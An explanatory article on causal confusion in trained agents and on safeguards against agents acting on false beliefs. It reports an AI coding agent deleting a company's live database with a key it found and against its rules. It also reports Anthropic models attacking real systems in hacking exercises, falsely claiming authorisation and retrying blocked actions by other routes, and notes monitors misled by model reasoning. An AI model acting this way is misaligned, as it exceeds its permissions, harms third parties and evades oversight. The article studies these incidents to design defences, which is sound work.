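With a simulator, the trainer can create a situation that exposes the false belief, for example by starting some episodes at position 6 without the key. Minimax regret training selects such situations automatically. Both approaches need a reward that is correct in the new situation.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) control the starting state and need neither a reward nor further questions to the expert. The expert demonstrates the task from many randomly chosen starting states. For each input, the method looks for a part of the starting state that correlates with both the input's first value and the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it hides that input. It then applies ordinary behavioural cloning to the remaining inputs.

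In the driving example, the trainer would start each run with a pedestrian at a random distance. That distance correlates with the camera's view of the road and with braking, so the policy keeps the view. At the first moment of the run, the distance doesn't correlate with the brake light because the driver hasn't yet had a chance to brake, so the method hides the light. The test uses this moment because the light would correlate with the distance soon afterward.

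Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the method will not hide a true cause. Their proof assumes that the random starts cover every possible state and that the expert always follows the same rule, reacts within a known number of steps and uses only inputs that reflect the state. The method may still keep a false cause. For instance, it would keep a distance sensor that the driver ignores, because the sensor's reading and the driver's braking both depend on the distance.

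The researchers tested the method on CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They added a coloured square to CartPole and a moving red dot to Reacher, both of which revealed the expert's previous action. The method did much better than ordinary cloning in both tasks. In CartPole, it nearly matched a policy trained on images where the researchers had covered the square by hand. The method fell further short in Reacher, probably because the compressed images did not fully separate the dot from the rest of the scene.

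### Only recordings

A trainer who has only recordings can hide random inputs during training and then let the finished policy use all of them. This keeps the policy from depending entirely on any one input, but it doesn't identify which inputs are false causes. De Haan and colleagues found that this helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than their search did. Of the three Atari games, it helped only in UpNDown.

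Shao and colleagues deal with a different problem, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the state and the expert's actions. They use an instrumental variable, which influences the state, is independent of the unrecorded factor, and affects the action only through the state.

Suppose the market price of an airline ticket is s and the airline's recorded price is a. Part of the market price, z, is predictable from older records. A recent cost shock, e, affects both prices:

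s = z + e

a = 2s + e

The expert's rule is to raise the price by 2 when the market price rises by 1. If z and e are independent and each has variance 1, ordinary regression overestimates this effect:

cov(s, a) / var(s) = 5/2 = 2.5

Using only the variation that comes from z gives the right answer:

cov(z, a) / cov(z, s) = 2/1 = 2

Shao and colleagues' method, DML-IL, applies this idea with neural networks. One network learns to predict the last k steps from the history before them. The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded actions, using these predicted steps as input instead of the real ones. Since the predictions cannot contain the recent shock, the policy cannot learn to respond to it. The history also gives the policy some information about things the expert knew but the records omit, such as the season.

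The method requires the hidden disturbance to add to the action and to become independent of its earlier values after k steps. The trainer must know k or an upper limit for it, and generally can't confirm the choice from data. A large k is safer but makes the predictions less informative. Shao and colleagues say the method suits problems such as ticket pricing but not every field. In healthcare, for example, they say hidden influences often don't simply add up.

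Each imitator learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps. In a simulated ticket market, DML-IL came closest to the expert, while ordinary cloning did little better than random pricing. DML-IL also did best on three simulated walking or running robots whose target speed was missing from the recordings. Its performance declined as k increased from 1 to 20. In the ticket market, most of its advantage over an earlier instrumental-variable method had disappeared by k = 20.

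### Language models rewarded for right answers

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) argues that rewarding a language model only for correct final answers can entrench false causal beliefs. In the machine room example, a model that predicts shutdowns from the lamp earns the same reward whether it attributes them to the lamp or the heat, so training reinforces whichever reasoning it used.

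Chang and Geng proved a version of this argument for two variables with a hidden common cause. A reward that depends only on the observed values of the two variables gives a learner no reason to reject a causal arrow from the first to the second. A learner that also records what happens when it sets the first variable can discover that the second doesn't change.

The argument applies better to rewards for predictions than to rewards for results, because a reward for results can already reflect an intervention. It does so if an agent removes the bulb and loses reward for every shutdown that follows.

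Their proposed remedy adds two terms to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = task loss + λ × epistemic regret + μ × consistency loss

Epistemic regret is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the results the agent predicts for an intervention and the results that actually follow. The consistency loss penalises invalid causal graphs, such as those with loops. An agent that blames the lamp expects shutdowns on 7% of days without the bulb, but the real rate is 22%, so its epistemic regret is:

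0.07 × ln(0.07/0.22) + 0.93 × ln(0.93/0.78) ≈ 0.08

The agent receives this penalty even if all its daily predictions are correct. But someone has to remove the bulb to reveal the error, and they must do so for a reason unrelated to the heat. If a technician removed it only on cool days, shutdowns would follow on 5% of those days, and the false model's prediction of 7% would look about right.

Chang and Geng did not train a language model with this penalty. They tested whether criticism of a model's causal reasoning could correct its answers within a conversation. They used 1,360 short scenarios where a correlation suggested that one thing caused another, but the correct answer was always that the evidence did not establish this. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers either questioned its answer in general terms or pointed out the causal error:

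| Model | Corrected after a general challenge | Corrected after causal criticism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 77.6% |

The large gains for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 probably overstate how much their reasoning improved. Every correction changed a yes to a no, and naming a bias strongly suggests that the answer should be no. The criticism in this experiment also used the benchmark's explanations of the errors, which a developer would not have for a new problem. Chang and Geng report that criticism also worked when its author did not know the correct answer. However, forceful criticism did more harm than good with GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

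The only test of the full cycle from feedback to changed behaviour was a small simulation, in which epistemic feedback outperformed outcome-only methods 38-fold. We therefore don't know whether the penalty would correct a language model's beliefs in training. If developers apply the penalty to written reasoning, a model might learn to mention confounders without letting them affect its decisions. Developers can also train a model by imitation to try to disprove its own hypotheses, which could help with errors nobody has identified yet.

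### Checking a repair

A repaired agent may pass the test that exposed its original error and still have a false causal model. If the trainer has hidden the brake light from the network, switching the light on and off can't affect the policy, whatever the policy now relies on. The agent may have learned to brake when the car is already slowing down, in which case it would still fail when it has to start braking, as it did when it relied on the light.

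A trainer can look for a replacement by hiding the true cause. If the trainer blacks out the pedestrians in the recordings and the policy still accurately predicts when braking starts, it must be relying on another input. The trainer can then apply the intervention test to the remaining inputs that correlate with braking, such as speed. Hiding them all would be a mistake, because a driver needs to know the car's speed.

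The retest should also use situations that played no part in the repair, since the agent may have just learned the cases that did. Dai and colleagues' tests of CIVIL on a real robot are a good example. During training on one task, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press. In the tests, the researchers moved the cup and other irrelevant objects at random and sometimes put the button in a part of the table where it had never been. They reported success separately for familiar and unfamiliar button positions.

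When a method hides parts of a compressed image, the trainer should check what those parts contain. De Haan and colleagues did this in Pong by changing the parts that their search had labelled as nuisance variables and turning the result back into a picture. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the symbol for the previous action changed or became unreadable. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parts also changed the ball and paddles.

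A repair can also wear off as training continues. *Breaking Habits* tested for this after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps by giving the T-Maze network the same observations twice, once with the original signal and once with the opposite colour, and comparing the action probabilities. By 100,000 steps, agents trained on values largely ignored the signal except at the start of the maze, although they still did well on their usual routes. A trainer should repeat the tests after any further training, on several agents trained from different random starts.

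## Keeping a working agent from acting on a false belief

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, the part of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It looked for an access key, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Within nine seconds, the live data and the backups on the same volume were gone.

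When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other parts of the system shared the volume. If that account is accurate, the agent's causal model lacked an arrow from the deletion to the live database.

The agent's reply is weak evidence of what it believed when it sent the command. It was answering a later question that invited a confession, and models readily confess when prompted. Anthropic saw this in Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a real company during a hacking exercise. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it had no permission. The PocketOS agent may have held the belief it described, or it may never have considered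 the live system. Rerunning the agent from just before the deletion, with added evidence about the volume, might have shown which, but neither Crane nor Railway reports such a test.

Crane also had a false model, having created the key to add and remove web domains without knowing that it could delete storage. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The key gave access to everything in the account. Narrower keys were available, but Railway's process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API that the agent used carried them out immediately.

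PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post uses that figure for how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover anything.

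### How sure an agent should be

Suppose an agent can act on a belief or use a slower method that is safe either way. Compared with the slower method, acting gains b if the belief is true and loses c if it is false. If the agent's confidence in the belief is p, the expected result of acting is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive only if:

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose deleting the volume saves ten minutes if the agent's belief is true and causes a 30-hour (1,800-minute) outage if it is false. The agent should then delete the volume only if its confidence in the belief exceeds 1,800/1,810, or about 99.4%.

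At 95% confidence, the expected loss from an outage is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 hours, against an expected gain of 9.5 minutes. But suppose a two-minute check would reliably reveal whether the live system uses the volume. The agent would then delete the volume only when it was safe to do so, and on average it would gain:

0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 minutes

With these figures, a reliable check is better than both alternatives whenever the agent's confidence is between 20% and about 99.9%. This may not hold if the check is unreliable. If the agent is 95% confident and the check misses one false belief in ten, outages still add an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,800 = 9 minutes. The average net saving is then 9.5 − 9 − 2 = −1.5 minutes, so the slower method is better.

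The required confidence depends heavily on whether someone can undo the mistake. For the same ten-minute gain, with invented costs in the first and last rows:

| Result of a mistake | Loss | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone restores the data in five minutes | 5 minutes | 33% |
| A 30-hour outage | 1,800 minutes | 99.4% |
| 2,000 hours of rebuilding lost records | 120,000 minutes | 99.99% |

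Trying a reversible action can be a sensible way to test a belief, because the agent learns whether the belief is true with little harm and can correct its model. If the action is irreversible and the belief is false, the agent discovers its mistake too late to undo the harm.

A false causal model can distort an agent's estimate of the loss as well as its confidence. If the model has no arrow from the volume to the live database, the agent won't consider an outage possible, so it may estimate the loss at a few minutes and set itself a low bar. It may also leave out losses to other people, such as Crane's customers, who had drivers arriving to collect cars on Saturday morning and no record of who the drivers were. It is therefore safer for developers to fix the bar in advance for whole classes of action, such as deleting storage, than to let the agent work it out case by case.

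Overconfidence defeats even a well-chosen bar. Suppose an agent acts whenever it reports at least 99.5% confidence, but is right in only 90% of those cases. Each action then loses an average of 171 minutes:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,800 = −171

### How accurate agents' confidence is

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of each model then inspected the finished code change and estimated the probability that it worked. This estimate is a causal prediction because it concerns what the change will do to the program.

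| Model | Average estimate | Changes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also did little to separate good changes from bad ones. Given one change that worked and one that failed, the models would rank the working one higher about 51 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude's confidence fell during the work in 97% of tasks, but it fell about as far whether or not the change was going to work.

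Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates about equally for all changes, by 11 points for working ones and 12 for failing ones. A standard statistical correction of its original estimates worked much better, reducing the gap to 1 point. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for failing changes than for working ones, which suggests that they had found real faults, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

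The models' predictions were also unreliable when they agreed. When the three models judged the tasks before anyone had written code, they all predicted the same outcome in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Training can also help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. Part of the reward for each statement was:

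1 − (r − Y)²

Here r is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The rule rewards the agent for stating its confidence honestly. If the true chance of success is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, while stating 95% earns 0.64. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12.

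The trained agent could recognise at its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent would need to do to notice a false belief it had formed during the attempt.

A gap of 12 points is also far too large for a bar of 99.4%. To show that an agent is wrong less than 0.6% of the time when it claims to be that sure, a developer would need about 500 such cases without an error. Stated confidence is therefore more useful for deciding when an agent should ask for help than for deciding when it can skip a check on an irreversible action.

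### Looking for evidence against a belief

An agent can also try to prove itself wrong before it acts. *Failing to Falsify* tested whether prompts could encourage this, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers and learns whether they fit.

The numbers 79, 43 and 31, for example, fit both "all prime" and "all positive". Suppose the true rule is "all positive" and the model guesses "all prime". Testing 7, 11 and 13 would get a yes under either rule, so the result doesn't show which one is right. Testing 4, 6 and 8 also gets a yes, which refutes the guess because those numbers aren't prime.

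The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for eleven settings in all. In settings where the model less strongly favoured tests that fitted its current guess, it tended to find the rule more often. They then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. With the first, the model had to take a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. With the second, it had to search for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement.

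The two prompts raised the success rate from 42% to an average of 56% in the six settings with reasoning. In the five without reasoning, the first prompt raised it by about 6 points and the second lowered it by about 6. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule 73% of the time without help and 78% with either prompt, so current models may benefit less from these prompts.

A developer can also train the habit into a model so that it needs no prompt. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 on tests that each model had proposed under the first prompt, then gave both models the blicket task, where an agent has to find which objects make a machine light up. The larger model's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, though the original model reached 86% when prompted. The smaller model did not improve significantly (32% to 34%). On competition mathematics, where each model could try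 again after a wrong answer, only the smaller one clearly improved. The habit can transfer to new tasks, but it is hard to predict from these results when it will.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 to treating confirming tests as a bias, because such a test can refute a guess when the true rule is narrower than the guess. For example, if the model guesses "all positive" and the true rule is "all prime", testing 4, 6 and 8 fits the guess but gets a no, which disproves it. *Failing to Falsify* acknowledges this and uses mostly broad rules, for which tests that contradict the guess are more useful. An agent at work, however, does not know whether the truth is broader or narrower than its belief.

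A better instruction for a working agent is to choose a test whose result would differ if the belief were false. The PocketOS agent could have confirmed that the volume existed and that its key worked, but both would have been true whether or not the live system used the volume. It could have tested the belief by listing every service attached to the volume.

### Noticing that none of the hypotheses fits

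Looking for counterexamples helps less when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. Alderete and colleagues studied this with their blicket games in which the rule changes without warning, so an agent that assumed a fixed rule had a misspecified model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two kinds of help.

The first was a written plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. The second was a monitor in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the latest messages and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they suggested that a rule had worked and then stopped working. If the rating was 6 or higher, the software sent the agent a message that the rule seemed to have changed and added a stage for investigating the change.

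In the hardest version, the new rule required three of the five objects together. Each kind of agent played 50 games:

| | Correct, if it kept testing after the change | Stopped just as the rule changed | Correct in all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 22 of 30 (73%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Plan | 31 of 33 (94%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Plan and monitor | 41 of 43 (95%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

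(The last column includes games where the agent answered before the rule changed, and was therefore right.)

The plan made the agent better at finding the new rule but no more accurate overall. The agent's orderly testing triggered the change more often, and it then frequently announced the old rule before running another test. The monitor reduced this error from 28% to 6%. The agent with no help made the error 14% of the time, and the difference between 14% and 6% could be chance.

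The monitor worked because the researchers had anticipated the kind of surprise it needed to detect. They also wrote monitors for random rules and for rules that depended on the order of the objects, but these did not reliably help. When the right objects lit the machine only some of the time, the monitor detected the randomness in 77% of games, yet the agent was no more accurate because it still could not distinguish an unlucky result from a wrong combination. The study used one family of models, and all four researchers were affiliated with the company Amigo AI. An independent test with other models would therefore be valuable.

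### Reminders and a way to stop

Anthropic's analysis of the hacking incidents tested two simpler measures. The first was a message telling the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The researchers inserted it into the Mythos 5 transcript near the model's harmful actions and reran the model from there. They varied how many turns the model took between reading the reminder and reaching the action:

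| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder could work without correcting the model's belief that the internet was simulated. Systems outside the task are off limits whether or not they are real, so an agent can follow the rule even while its causal model is still false.

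But a few turns of the model's own activity greatly weakened the effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. Software that runs an agent should therefore repeat the rule just before each risky action, instead of stating it only at the start. Anthropic's experiment does not show whether the rule would work as well after many repetitions.

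The second measure was to let the model give up. The internal research model had begun looking for other systems after its target machine shut down. In the reruns, the researchers told it that if a failure in its environment made the task impossible, it could end the task with a command, without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. In reruns that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it ended the task within four turns every time. In reruns that started after it had deliberated about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. An agent may therefore be easier to stop before it has worked out a reason to continue.

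Correcting the model's belief was less effective than letting the model stop. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real systems, but it always began searching for simulated ones. Each search gave it another chance to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

An agent also needs a working way to end its task. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a configuration error blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime it broke into a stranger's machine.

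An agent that is allowed to stop may give up on work it could have finished. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version of the model with the exercises and another without them, and it also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

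The company now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the exercises. In a later experiment, it took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### Checks outside the agent

Reminders and prompts work only if the agent follows them. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules against destructive commands and later acknowledged doing so. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice and that the systems an agent acts on have to enforce the limits.

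Narrow permissions are the most direct way to keep an agent from acting on a false belief. If every key the agent could reach had worked only in staging, its command would have failed whatever it believed. Railway offers keys for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and can restrict a project key to one environment, such as staging. Crane objects that customers cannot limit a key to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A key restricted to staging protects the live system from an agent that confuses the two environments. If the agent instead misunderstands what a deletion does, a key restricted to domain changes protects stored data. Either restriction on the key the agent found would have helped. Developers also have to look for every key on the machine, because this agent used one that nobody had given it for the task.

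A dry run reports what a command would do without carrying it out. Railway's dashboard similarly collects proposed changes and displays them for review before they take effect. A dry run can correct a false causal model only if it includes effects that the agent has not thought of. For example, the message "one volume will be deleted" would fit the belief that only staging was affected, while a list of the live services using the volume would contradict it. Trying the command on a test copy has the same limitation, since a copy without the connection to the live system cannot show effects that depend on that connection.

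For irreversible actions, Crane wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete alone, such as approval by text message or email. Prisma, which makes database software, has built a check of this kind. Its tool blocks the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person explicitly consents. The check works only if the tool detects the agent and the command passes through the tool. Railway's interface handled the PocketOS agent's request exactly like one from an ordinary script.

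If the agent writes its own approval request, the person who reads it may come to share the agent's false belief. "Delete unused staging volume" sounds harmless, but the agent may be wrong that the volume is unused. The system that carries out the command should therefore write the request from its own records and include what else depends on the volume. People who have to approve everything are likely to stop reading the requests, so developers should require approval only for actions that could cause a large loss.

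A second model can review actions that people have no time to check. Anthropic tested whether a reviewer in its coding product, which can block each action before it takes effect, would have stopped the hacking incidents. The reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's actions looked like normal parts of a hacking exercise. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route.

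An agent's false belief can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic had another monitor review the transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But it caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing when it could see only the actions. Running a monitor once with the agent's reasoning and once without it would have caught both incidents.

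Some mistakes will get past all of these checks, so it matters whether anyone can undo them. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now also delays deleting a volume's backups. This helps if someone notices the loss within two days. Other customers cannot count on a rescue like the one PocketOS received. In *Database Recovery*, a thread started by persone950, Railway's support bot told a customer who had accidentally deleted a live database that the company does not recover data lost through users' own actions. A backup at a separate provider, under a key that the agent cannot reach, would still be available after the two days had passed.
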